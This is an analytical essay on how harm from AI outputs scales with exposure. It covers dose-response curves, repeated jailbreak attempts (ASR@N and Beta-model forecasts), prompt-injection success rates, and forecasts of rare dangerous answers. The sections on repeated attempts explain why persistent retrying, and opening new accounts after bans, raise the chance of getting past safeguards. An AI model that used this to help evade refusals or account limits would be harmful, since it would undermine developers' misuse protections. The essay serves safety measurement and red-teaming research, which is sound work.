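# Whether harm from AI outputs grows in proportion to exposure

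## Outputs, exposures and the rule that harm is proportional to both

Linear aggregation is the usual way of estimating how much harm an AI system does. It multiplies the number of times people encounter answers or actions that could hurt them by the chance that any one of these does damage and by the size of the damage. Doubling the exposure therefore doubles the estimated harm. The rule gives a person's hundredth exposure the same weight as the first and takes no account of who is exposed. Radiation scientists have long argued over the same rule, and much of the vocabulary comes from their field and from toxicology.

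Suppose that two services each give 10,000 bad answers a month. A search assistant gives one each to 10,000 people, and a companion app gives 100 each to 100 people. The answers are identical, and each assures the user that some mistaken belief is correct. Whether the two services do equal harm, as the proportional rule implies, depends on the belief. If users believe that the pharmacy closes at nine when it closes at six, each makes one wasted trip and the companion app's other 99 assurances do no further harm, so the app does a hundredth of the search assistant's harm. If they believe that the neighbours are spying, most may shrug off one such reply but not a hundred in a month. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about affectionate and flattering replies from chatbots: one may be benign where repeated or escalating ones are not.

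### Outputs, people and doses

An *output* is one response or action that an AI system produces. An *exposure* is one occasion on which a person meets an output that could harm them. A defamatory paragraph with a thousand readers is one output and a thousand exposures, while an answer that nobody reads is one output and no exposures. An *attempt* is one try by a user to obtain a harmful output, such as instructions for breaking into a company's network. In that case, the user is usually not the victim.

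*Dose* is the amount of exposure one person receives, measured by, for example, the number of bad answers, hours of conversation or intensity. The *dose-response curve* relates dose to the size or probability of harm, and a curve for one unit of dose may not hold for another. *Expected harm* is the average harm over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, so a 1% chance of losing $10,000 is an expected harm of $100.

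Counting messages can give quite different results from counting people. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.07% of the users active in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. For heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, the shares are 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages. To calculate a dose, meaning the number of such messages per affected user, we also need to know how many messages people send. If the average were 70 a week (an illustrative figure), each user with signs of psychosis or mania would account for ten such messages, and each user with signs of attachment for fourteen. These are signs of trouble in users rather than faults in replies, but a count of bad answers needs the same conversion before we can learn anything about people from it.

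### The formula and what it holds fixed

Linear aggregation is the formula

H = N × p × h

where H is total expected harm, N the number of exposures, p the probability that an exposure does harm, and h the severity of the harm when it occurs. If each of the 10,000 bad answers has a 2% chance of costing its reader $500, then H is 10,000 × 0.02 × $500, or $100,000, for the search assistant and the companion app alike. Published models of misuse have the same form, among them Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, and Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, though their N counts attacks rather than exposures.

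N is the same whether two exposures reach one person or two, whether they come an hour or a year apart, and whatever their order. The rule also requires that harm not affect N, which is doubtful if a person whom the system has misled returns to it for more outputs.

Under this rule, the chance of harm (p) and its severity (h) are the same for every exposure, regardless of what came earlier in the conversation or what the person already believes.

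Averages add up whether or not events are independent, so the formula for the total still works when exposures differ in their chance of harm or when harms come in clusters. But multiplying the average p by the average h can give the wrong answer when the two vary together. If half of all exposures carry a 1% chance of a $100 loss and the other half a 3% chance of a $300 loss, the average chance is 2% and the average loss is $200. Multiplying them gives $4 per exposure, but the correct figure is $5. The formula gives the right answer only if h is the average over the exposures that actually did harm, which is $250. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, expect p and h to rise together in AI agents, systems that take actions such as moving funds. One successful attack can make a harmful action more likely, hide it from the people who might have reversed it,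 and widen what the agent can reach. Nagaraj and Lee call this "wrong-way risk", a term from credit markets.

For a past period, then, the formula holds whatever the shape of the dose-response curve, because h is defined as the month's total harm divided by the number of harmful exposures. The formula becomes an empirical claim when someone applies the same p and h to a different N, or to the same N among different people.

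### Four shapes

A dose-response curve can be straight, so that each unit of exposure adds the same harm. It can also be convex, with each unit adding more harm than the one before, or concave, with each adding less. Or it can have a threshold, a dose below which there is little or no harm. The formulas in the table are the simplest examples of each.

| Shape | Harm at dose d | Dose 1 | Dose 2 | Dose 4 | Dose 8 |
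|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | d | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Convex | d² | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
| Concave | √d | 1 | 1.4 | 2 | 2.8 |
| Threshold | 0 up to dose 3, then d − 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 |

Real curves may change shape as exposure increases. A curve that gives the probability of harm has to flatten eventually, because a probability cannot exceed 1. Many drugs produce an S-shaped curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, and then levels off.

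A curve for a population is also an average over people who may each respond differently. Suppose eight people have sharp thresholds for harm, one at dose 1, another at dose 2, and so on up to 8. The share harmed at dose d is then d/8, which is a straight line even though no individual's curve is straight. The line is good enough for estimating total harm, provided that the heavy users are not also the people most easily harmed.

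To estimate the risk of low doses, most radiation protection bodies assume that the straight line seen at high doses continues downward with no threshold. In the words of the EPA, the US environmental regulator, "If the exposure doubles, the risk also doubles." *Challenges in defining thresholds for health effects*, which concerns asbestos and silica, gives two of the arguments for leaving out a threshold. One is that some cancers begin with all-or-nothing damage that a single molecule can cause. The other is that where cases already occur for reasons nobody fully understands, even the smallest dose may add to a process already under way rather than start from zero.

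*The 2007 Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* (ICRP, 2007) keeps the assumption that the risk of cancer and heritable disease rises in proportion to radiation dose, and uses that assumption to justify adding doses together. For malformations after exposure in the womb, it accepts a threshold dose. The shape of the curve therefore depends on the kind of harm rather than the agent that causes it, so there is no reason to expect a single curve for all the harms a chatbot might cause.

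ICRP also warns against multiplying trivial doses by large populations to calculate cancer deaths. A straight line can still be a sound tool for comparing two protection procedures, even if it predicts deaths poorly. UNSCEAR (2012), the United Nations' scientific committee on radiation, gives the same advice about doses at or below natural background, because the risk at such low doses is very uncertain. The Health Physics Society (2024), a body of radiation-safety specialists, goes further. It holds that such calculations lead to "unsupportable claims" of cancer risk, and cites laboratory evidence that a dose has less effect when it arrives slowly than when it arrives fast.

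Radiation scientists know most about high doses, from the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki among others, and extrapolate down to low ones. People who test a chatbot one answer at a time know about a dose of 1 and tend to extrapolate up, to users who may receive hundreds. If harm is convex, assuming that it is proportional to dose overstates it in the first case and understates it in the second. In the convex row of the table, a line from zero through the harm at dose 8 puts the harm at dose 1 at 8, which is eight times too high. A line from zero through the harm at dose 1 puts the harm at dose 8 at 8, when the true figure is 64.

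### Three quantities that share the name of risk

If N is the number of outputs, rather than exposures, and each output is harmful with probability p, the expected number of harmful outputs is N × p. This number grows in proportion to N as long as p stays constant.

If outputs are independent and each has probability p of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful output among N is 1 − (1 − p)^N, where (1 − p)^N is the chance that all of them are harmless. This curve is concave because another output can be the first harmful one only if all the earlier ones were harmless, which becomes less likely as N grows. With p at 1%, a thousand outputs yield ten harmful ones on average, and the chance of at least one is 99.996%. Another thousand outputs double the expected number to twenty but barely change the chance of at least one.

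Then there is the harm that each harmful output does, about which neither formula has anything to tell us.

These are easy to confuse. Nagaraj and Lee use the second formula for the chance that an agent takes at least one harmful action before anyone reviews its work. Doubling the number of steps slightly less than doubles that chance when the risk per step is small, although they write that it raises the chance "super-linearly". At 1% per step, the chance is 9.6% after 10 steps and 18.2% after 20. In general, doubling the steps multiplies a chance P by 2 − P, which is always below 2. They are right that more unreviewed steps mean more risk. But for the chance to grow faster than the number of steps, the risk per step would have to increase during the episode, and it is constant in their formula.

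The type of harm determines whether the chance of at least one failure or the expected number of failures matters more. When an agent leaks a customer database, the first leak does nearly all the damage, so the chance of at least one leak matters more. When a chatbot gives wrong drug doses to patients who have no connection to one another, each error harms a different person, so the expected number of errors matters more. The claim that "risk is nonlinear" can mean three things. It may mean that the failure rate rises, which transcripts can settle. It may mean that the chance of at least one failure is not proportional to the number of outputs, which is mathematically true of any system with a failure rate above zero. Or it may mean that the tenth bad answer hurts a person more than the first did, which can be tested only by following the people affected.

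### Repetition, concentration and scale

Total exposure doesn't show how exposure grew or how it is distributed. *Repetition* is exposing one person many times. *Concentration* is how unevenly a fixed total of exposure is spread across people. *Scale* is the number of users. The table below starts with 1,000 people who have two exposures each and changes one thing at a time, using the four formulas above to calculate harm.

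| Case | People exposed | Dose each | Total exposures | Straight | Convex | Concave | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 2 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 1,414 | 0 |
| More scale | 2,000 | 2 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 2,828 | 0 |
| More repetition | 1,000 | 4 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| More concentration | 500 | 4 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 8,000 | 1,000 | 500 |

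Doubling the number of users doubles the harm on every curve in the table, however steep, as long as the new users behave like the old ones and one person's harm does not depend on another's. A company whose user base has doubled can therefore be fairly confident in doubling last year's harm estimate. It cannot be if the same users have instead doubled their use, even though N has risen by the same amount.

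Repetition moves a person along the curve, but harm may depend on more than the number of exposures. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, argue that accumulation is "more than a count of small failures". Hearing a claim again can make it more credible, and details that a user gave away separately can reveal more once somebody combines them. A later reply can also correct an earlier one. Two people who have received the same number of bad answers may therefore have suffered quite different amounts of harm, and a curve that plots harm against that number shows only the average.

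Concentration doesn't change N, so it is the hardest of the three to notice in aggregate statistics. It is also the only difference between the search assistant and the companion app, which give the same 10,000 answers. On the straight curve, each does 10,000 units of harm. The search assistant also does 10,000 on the convex and concave curves, but the companion app does 1,000,000 on the convex curve and 1,000 on the concave one. With a threshold at dose 3, the search assistant does no harm and the companion app does 9,700 units.

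## Repeated attempts at the same harmful request

A user who asks for help breaking into a company's network and gets a refusal can ask again. A language model's output is partly random, so a request that fails nine times may succeed on the tenth. Safety tests often measure one attempt per request. To estimate what a determined user can do, a developer also needs to know how the chance of success grows with the number of attempts.

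### Expected successes and the chance of at least one

As with harmful outputs, the expected number of successes in N attempts is N × p, where p is the average chance of success per attempt. If attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^N. This chance rises by less with each additional attempt, and it never exceeds N × p because no attempt adds more than p.

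Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) calculate this for a p of 1% in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. The chance of at least one success is 1% after one attempt, about 60% after 90 and about 98% after 400. The single-attempt rate therefore greatly understates a persistent user's chance of success. Multiplying that rate by the number of attempts overstates the chance, giving 90% after 90 attempts and an impossible 400% after 400.

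When N × p is small, it nearly equals the chance of at least one success in N attempts. *LaCache* (2026), a paper on the security of a system for reusing stored chatbot answers, reports a 0.42% success rate per attempt for one type of attack. At that rate, 50 attempts have a 19% chance of at least one success, while N × p is 21%. At about 164 attempts, the chance is 50% and N × p is 69%.

Someone who wants instructions needs them only once and will probably stop after the first success. For this user, N × p is still the expected number of successes if N counts only the attempts actually made. A user who is prepared to try 400 times at 1% makes about 98 attempts on average, and 98 × 1% is the same 98% as before. A company can therefore estimate how many harmful answers it gave by multiplying the number of attempts in its logs by p. If it instead uses the number of attempts that users would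 be willing to make, its estimate will be too high.

The upper limit of N × p can also be used to work out a minimum success rate per attempt from the overall success rate. According to the second update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), sophisticated attackers could get past safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts. Their average success rate per attempt must then have been at least 5%, whether or not they learned from earlier attempts.

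Nguyen and colleagues also tested repetition directly, using 50 harmful requests and Llama 2-7B, a small and now old model. None of the requests succeeded when tried once. When they tried each request 100 times with the same wording, a second model acting as judge found at least one success for half of the requests. An informal check by hand gave 42%. A cruder test, which counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success, gave 100%, partly because it counted some incoherent answers.

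Repetition magnifies a judge's mistakes as well as a model's. Nguyen and colleagues consider a judge who wrongly calls 1% of harmless answers successes. They calculate that, if the errors were independent, this judge would report a success for 39.5% of requests after 50 attempts at each, even if the model never gave a harmful answer. An error rate that is tolerable for single answers can therefore ruin a test that looks for one success among many attempts.

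### Why the average rate is not enough

The usual measure of success over repeated attempts is ASR@N (attack success rate at N attempts), the share of harmful requests for which at least one of N attempts succeeds. ASR@1 is the ordinary single-attempt rate.

The formula above gives the correct ASR@N from ASR@1 only if all requests are equally difficult. Suppose one request succeeds 18% of the time and another never does, so ASR@1 is 9%. After 100 attempts at each, the first has almost certainly succeeded at least once and the second has not, so ASR@100 is 50%. If both requests succeeded 9% of the time, ASR@1 would be the same but ASR@100 would be 99.99%.

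This is a case of Jensen's inequality. The average of a concave function over several values is no higher than the function's value at their average, and for a fixed N of two or more, 1 − (1 − p)^N is concave in p as well as in N. With 100 attempts at p = 9%, success is already nearly certain, so raising p to 18% adds almost nothing, but lowering it to zero makes success impossible. Differences between requests can therefore only reduce ASR@N for a given average rate.

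In published results on prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that a model reads, success rates rise more slowly with repeated attempts than the equal-rate formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures from the security firm Gray Swan for an older Anthropic model. Strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the last two figures would be 38% and 99%. For OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol, Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, reports 3.1% on one attempt and 20.0% within fifteen, where the formula predicts 38%. Differences in difficulty would produce such a shortfall, but so would attempts that resemble one another and therefore tend to fail together, and the published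 totals aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

They do show how much depends on the number of attempts. Anthropic's Opus 5 gave way 2.0% of the time within fifteen attempts, less often than Sol did on a single attempt. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.8 gives both the success rate per attempt and the share of test scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. VentureBeat reported earlier that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.2 did not show how its rates changed over repeated attempts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates use measurements that aren't comparable. Comparing one model's per-attempt rate with another's fifteen-attempt rate would be an example.

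### The Beta model

Predicting ASR@N therefore requires knowing how the success probabilities are distributed across requests. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this, called SABER. With it, a developer can make a modest number of attempts at each request and estimate the success rate for a much larger number.

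They assume that each request has its own success probability p, which stays the same across attempts, and that these probabilities follow a Beta distribution. This is a family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two positive numbers, α and β. The distribution's average, α/(α + β), is ASR@1. If α is below 1, the curve rises steeply as p approaches zero, so many requests hardly ever succeed.

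A request with probability p survives N attempts with probability (1 − p)^N. Averaging this over the Beta distribution gives the share of requests that have not yet succeeded:

1 − ASR@N = [Γ(α+β) / Γ(β)] × [Γ(β+N) / Γ(α+β+N)]

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that are not whole, so that Γ(4) is 3 × 2 × 1. When N is large, the second bracket is close to N^(−α), and therefore

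ASR@N ≈ 1 − [Γ(α+β) / Γ(β)] × N^(−α)

Feng and colleagues use α = 0.4 and β = 4 in a simulation. With these values, ASR@1 is 0.4/4.4, or about 9%. After 100 attempts, about 27% of requests have still not succeeded (Γ(4.4)/Γ(4) × 100^(−0.4) ≈ 1.69 × 0.158), so ASR@100 is about 73%. The same calculation gives 89% at 1,000 attempts. The table compares these figures with those expected if every request had the average success rate.

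| Attempts | Expected successes per request | Chance of at least one if every request has the 9.1% rate | ASR@N in the Beta model, exact | ASR@N in the Beta model, approximate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 9.1% | 9.1% | below zero |
| 10 | 0.9 | 61% | 41% | 33% |
| 100 | 9.1 | 99.99% | 74% | 73% |
| 1,000 | 91 | over 99.99% | 89% | 89% |

The approximation is useless for one attempt, poor for ten, and good for 100 or more. Feng and colleagues provide a correction for small numbers of attempts.

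The Beta column rises slowly because each failure lowers the chance that the next attempt will succeed. In this model, that chance after k failures in a row is α/(α + β + k), which is 9.1% at the start, 2.8% after ten failures and 0.4% after a hundred. The chance falls because the easy requests have already succeeded, not because any request has become harder, so a request that has survived a hundred attempts is probably a difficult one.

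Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, had already explained the term N^(−α). For any single request, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially. The average of this chance across requests shrinks much more slowly, as a power of N, because after many attempts it comes almost entirely from the few requests with tiny success rates. They proved that, under mild conditions, this power law appears only if the distribution of success rates follows a power law near zero. One model in their data, Llama 3 8B, was an exception. Every request succeeded within the number of attempts allowed, so no requests with tiny success rates remained to slow the average, and the model's success rate rose faster than a power law predicts. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026) instead derives a power law from a theoretical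 model based on the physics of spin systems.

### How well the forecasts work

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public collection. They combined three attack methods, two models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) and two automatic judges into twelve cases. In each case they made 10,000 attempts per request, enough to measure ASR@1000 accurately. They then drew 100 of those attempts per request at random, used only these to predict ASR@1000, and repeated this five times.

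They prefer to forecast from the measured ASR@100, using the Beta model only to extend it. For 1,000 attempts, they multiply the share of requests for which the first 100 all failed by (100/1,000)^α, which is 0.40 if α is 0.4. If the first 100 attempts all fail for 26% of requests, all 1,000 should fail for about 10%.

Over the twelve cases, the forecast was off by an average of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the baseline. The baseline takes the share of successes in a request's 100 attempts as its true probability, puts this into the at-least-one formula and averages the results. It was too low in eleven cases, and in the twelfth both the forecast and the true value were 100%. The error comes mainly from requests that failed all 100 times, because the baseline gives them a success probability of zero. A request with a true success rate of 0.5% has a 61% chance of failing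 100 times in a row, yet it is 99% likely to succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts. With 200 attempts per request, the baseline's average error fell to 5.5 points, compared with 1.3 for SABER.

The forecasting method can also estimate how many attempts a given success rate would require. In one case, Feng and colleagues used 200 attempts per request to predict that ASR@N would reach 95% after 466 attempts, and it took 484. In another, they predicted 382 attempts, and it took 320.

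Ranking attacks or defences by a single attempt can mislead, because the order can change with more attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, the fitted values of α and β imply an ASR@1 of roughly 27% for one attack method and 15% for another, but the second had overtaken the first by 15 attempts. After 1,000 attempts, the first had succeeded on 75% of requests and the second on 93%. The first method had an α of 0.16, meaning that it worked easily on some requests and almost never on many others. The second had an α of 0.37. Feng and colleagues say at one point that a small α means rapid growth, but their formula and the results for these two methods imply the reverse.

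The error of 1.66 points calls for caution because it measures how well SABER predicts a judge's verdicts, and the judges disagree by more than that. For one combination of method and model, ASR@1000 was 98% according to one judge and 88% according to the other. The Beta distribution passed a statistical test of fit in nine of the twelve cases, was marginal in one and failed in two. SABER also fits the Gray Swan figures above less well. With α set to 0.37 and β to 7.5, it reproduces the 4.7% at one attempt and the 63% at 100, but predicts 28% at ten, where the measured rate was 33.6%.

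A harder problem is that some requests may never succeed. Under a Beta distribution every request has some chance, so ASR@N approaches 100% as N grows. If a fraction π of requests is unbreakable, ASR@N levels off at 1 − π instead. Feng and colleagues give a version of the formula for this case, but telling the two cases apart takes very many attempts. A request with a success rate of 0.1% has about a 90% chance of failing 100 times in a row, and it would then look the same as one that can't be broken. Feng and colleagues were able to check their forecast for 1,000 attempts from a test of 100, but a forecast for a million from the same test would depend almost entirely on the assumed shape of the distribution near zero.

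Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, also fitted a Beta distribution to a small number of attempts. They compared the forecasts with 10,000 real attempts per problem, for mathematics and programming as well as harmful requests. The common alternative, extending a straight line on logarithmic axes, sometimes predicted success rates above 100%. They recommend spending most of a test's attempts on the hardest requests, because whether an easy request succeeds 25% or 75% of the time makes almost no difference over many attempts. All of these forecasts concern repeated attempts at the same requests rather than rare failures among many different requests.

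### Does risk amplify?

Feng and colleagues write that models which seem robust on a single attempt can experience "rapid and nonlinear risk amplification" when attackers make many attempts. The rise is rapid and nonlinear, but it slows as attempts increase. ASR@N is an average of concave curves, one for each request, so it is also concave whatever the mix of requests. In the worked example, the first 100 attempts add 74 percentage points and the next 900 add 16.

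The phrase is right as a warning against using ASR@1 as the chance that a determined user succeeds, since in the example ASR@1 is eight times too low for a user who makes 100 attempts. But it does not follow that harm grows faster than the number of attempts. If 1,000 users each make one attempt at a request of their own, drawn from the same mix, about 91 of them succeed. If ten users each make 100 attempts at their own request instead, the total number of attempts is the same, but only about seven users succeed. If the damage depends on how many people obtain something dangerous, multiplying attempts by ASR@1 overstates the damage from the ten users by a factor of more than twelve.

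A user may also need a method to work every time. For this case, a better measure is the share of requests for which all N attempts succeed, which *The Great Pretender* (2026) studies with the same set-up. This share falls as N grows. With α = 0.4 and β = 4, it drops from 9.1% for one attempt to 2.4% for two. If every request had the average success rate, the figure for two attempts would be 0.8%. Differences between requests raise it here because the easy requests succeed repeatedly.

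ASR@N counts an attack that works on the first attempt the same as one that works on the thousandth. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) proposes a measure that discounts each success by the number of additional queries it took, on the grounds that an attack needing more queries is less of a threat.

### Users who learn, and limits on attempts

Everything so far assumes that attempts are independent and that a request's success probability does not change. In the test of SABER, the 100 attempts used for the forecast and the 1,000 attempts being forecast came from the same pool of independent attempts. The small error is therefore evidence for the Beta distribution but has no bearing on independence. Kazdan and colleagues state that their model excludes users who adapt each attempt to the results of earlier ones.

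A user who learns from earlier attempts can bend the curve upwards for a while, so that each attempt adds more to the chance of at least one success than the one before. If the chance of success is 1% on the first attempt, 2% on the second, 3% on the third and 4% on the fourth, the chance of at least one success in four attempts is 9.7%, compared with about 4% if every attempt had a 1% chance. For an attempt to add more than the one before, its chance of success has to rise from p to above p/(1 − p), because the user may already have succeeded. At 1% a tiny rise is enough, but at 50% no rise is enough. Learning can therefore make the curve convex only while each attempt is still unlikely to succeed. An attempt's chance of success can also change because of what has already been said in a long conversation, even if the user has learned nothing.

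Learning also limits what a record of failures can prove. If 6,000 independent attempts of one kind all fail, the success rate for attempts of that kind is very probably below 0.05%. Willison (2026), commenting on a system that had withstood 6,000 attempts at prompt injection, notes that this doesn't guarantee it would withstand a more sophisticated approach. The 0.05% figure is based on the attempts people made, so it is weak evidence of how often a better one would succeed.

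Developers can stop users from trying again. With a limit of ten attempts, a user who succeeds 1% of the time has a 9.6% chance of succeeding at least once. Account bans have a similar effect without a fixed limit. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure gets the account closed with probability b, the chance of ever succeeding is p/(p + b(1 − p)). With p at 1% and b at 10%, this is 9.2%, however long the user is willing to keep trying. Without bans it would approach 100%. A user who can open four more accounts after the first has a 38% chance, so bans work better when developers can recognize someone who returns under a new account. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) says more generally that monitoring users depends on linking their activity to a stable identity, and suggests stronger identity or payment checks. *LaCache* observes that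 making the hundred or more attempts needed for an even chance of success would make an attacker far more visible to ordinary monitoring.

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, measure success against time rather than the number of attempts. Their hypothetical developer suspends and then bans users who keep making suspicious requests, checks identities to make new accounts harder to obtain, and updates its defences daily against methods that have been discovered. Testers try to get a set of harmful requests answered. To avoid constant interruptions, the developer does not ban them, but tells them when it would have done so and adds to their recorded time. A separate group measures how long it takes to regain access after a ban. The resulting curve of requests answered against hours spent can reflect both what attackers learn and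 the limits placed on them. Time is also closer than the number of attempts to what deters people, since a safeguard that eventually fails can still take up more of an attacker's time than the model saves.

This approach also assumes independence, in this case between whole projects by different people, each lasting at least two weeks. Clymer and colleagues warn that they make assumptions, "some of which are false", though they think all of them can be made cautious enough. Independence between users is probably one of the false ones, because people share what they find. If one person succeeds after a thousand attempts, everyone else may then have a method that works the first time, and the number of successes would jump in a way that no individual's curve predicts. In Clymer and colleagues' example simulation of such a discovery, risk passes the developer's limit after three months, which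 leaves time to repair the safeguards or restrict access. They say that a threat requiring only a few requests or a few days could leave too little time.

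## Rare failures that appear only at large scale

A developer tests a chatbot with 900 queries, finds no dangerous answers and releases it to users who send 90,000. If a fraction p of answers is dangerous, the chance that 900 independent queries all get safe answers is (1 − p)^900, which falls to 5% when p is 0.33%. At the usual 95% confidence level, the test therefore cannot rule out failure rates up to 0.33%. At that rate, 90,000 queries would produce about 300 dangerous answers.

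This is an instance of the rule of three, by which the upper limit on the failure rate after n trials without a failure is about 3/n. The 3 is roughly the natural logarithm of 20, because a 5% chance is one in 20. The limit is not an estimate of the true rate, which may be zero. To lower the limit for 90,000 queries from 300 failures to one, the developer would need 270,000 test queries without a failure, three times the number of queries in the deployment.

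The rule also assumes that testers recognize a failure the first time it occurs, which is optimistic for a kind nobody has seen before. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, looked for new types of misbehaviour in about 700,000 samples of real use of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and found none. The rule of three would put the upper limit at 0.0004%. Their limit was higher, at 0.0029%, because they assumed their audit would reliably notice a new type only if it occurred at least ten times, and allowed for up to ten new types. They also warn that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not show up in a simulation of one million. The chance of it appearing is about 10%.

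### Forecasting from near misses

A query that received a safe answer may have had a 1% chance of a dangerous one, or a chance of one in a trillion. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference to forecast failures that a test has not yet produced. It starts from the *elicitation probability*, the probability that a single answer to a given query shows a particular unwanted behaviour. A tester can estimate this by sending the same query many times. If the behaviour is producing one exact sentence, the tester can instead calculate it from the probabilities that the model assigns to each successive word.

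The method then works as follows:

1. Draw m test queries from the same mix that users will send, and find the elicitation probability p of each.
2. Convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. A higher p gives a higher score.
3. Take the ten highest scores and pair each with the share of queries that score at least as high. This share is about 1/(m + 1) for the highest score, 2/(m + 1) for the next, and so on.
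4. Fit a straight line, log(share) = a × score + b, to these ten points.
5. For a deployment of n queries, find the score at which the line reaches a share of 1/n, and convert this score back into a probability.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has at least 0.1%. The corresponding scores are −2.63 and −1.93, so a tenfold drop in the share of queries raises the score by 0.69, which is equivalent to taking the square root of the probability. If this linear trend continues, one query in 10,000 will have an elicitation probability of at least 3.2%, and one in 100,000 at least 18%. Sampling one answer per query in the original test would almost certainly have produced no failures.

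The case for a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of extremes such as record floods. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, in which the logarithm of the share falls in a nearly straight line as the score rises. The theory does not guarantee this pattern or determine how large a test must be before the line becomes straight.

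They use the line to forecast three measures:

- *Worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability among the n queries. In the example, the forecast for 100,000 queries is 18%.
- *Behaviour frequency* is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. In the example, about one query in 38,000 exceeds 10%. Despite its name, this is not the share of answers that show the behaviour.
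- *Aggregate risk* is the chance that at least one of the n queries produces the behaviour when the model answers each once. This is the at-least-one formula with a separate probability for each query, 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). It can be high even when worst-query risk is low, because many small chances add up.

### How accurate the forecasts were

For the main experiments, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries meant to draw out harmful information on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models, all of which are now old. They split the queries into small test sets and large sets that represented deployment, so they could compare each forecast with the true result.

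Of the misuse forecasts that used 900 queries to predict worst-query risk across 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all combinations of test size (100 to 1,000) and deployment size (10,000 to 90,000), 72% were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. Since the forecasts within a factor of ten were off by at most one order of magnitude, the others must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000. Most of these misses involved very small probabilities, however, and the average difference between the forecast and true probabilities was below two percentage points.

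The baseline was a log-normal model, which fits a bell curve to all the scores and so extrapolates from ordinary queries rather than the riskiest ones. Its forecasts had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude, and 72% of them were too low, compared with 34% for the straight line. This difference matters more than the one in average error, because a developer who relies on a forecast that is too low can end up releasing an unsafe model.

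The straight line's advantage was greater for behaviour frequency, where its average error was a factor of six or seven and the baseline's was a factor in the thousands. For aggregate risk, forecast from 1,000 queries to as many as 500,000, the straight line's average error was a factor of about 20 and the baseline's was about 330.

In most of these tests the unwanted behaviour was one exact sentence, or a key word within it, because calculating the probability of either takes little compute. A model can give the same information in many other wordings, so the probability of one sentence can be far below the probability of a harmful answer. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which they sampled 100 to 500 answers per query and looked for a key word anywhere in each. When no test query had an elicitation probability above 50% but at least one deployment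 query did, the forecast correctly predicted that a deployment query would exceed 50% in 75% of cases.

All these results assume that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. The simulated attackers also don't change their queries in response to the model's answers. No deployment was more than a thousand times larger than its test, whereas a popular chatbot may receive billions of queries.

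### Cheaper estimates of rare outputs

Sampling hundreds of answers to every query takes a lot of compute, and it still misses elicitation probabilities well below 1%. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) reduce the number of samples needed by using importance sampling, a standard technique for rare events. They make an unsafe version of the model by weakening the pattern of internal activity associated with refusals. They then sample answers from this version and weight each one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version.

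If the unsafe version gives a certain harmful answer 4,000 times as often as the original does, each occurrence counts as 1/4,000 of a harmful answer. Suppose 200 of 500 samples from the unsafe version are harmful and all have this weight. The estimated rate of harmful answers from the original model is then 200/4,000 divided by 500, or one in 10,000. If the tester had taken the 500 samples from the original model instead, they would have had a 95% chance of seeing no harmful answers.

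Angell and colleagues compared their estimates with 10,000 ordinary samples per request, using 313 harmful requests and five open-weight models. Their estimates generally matched the results of ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The ordinary samples also showed that small elicitation probabilities are common. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once with its most likely words, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it was sampled 10,000 times per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

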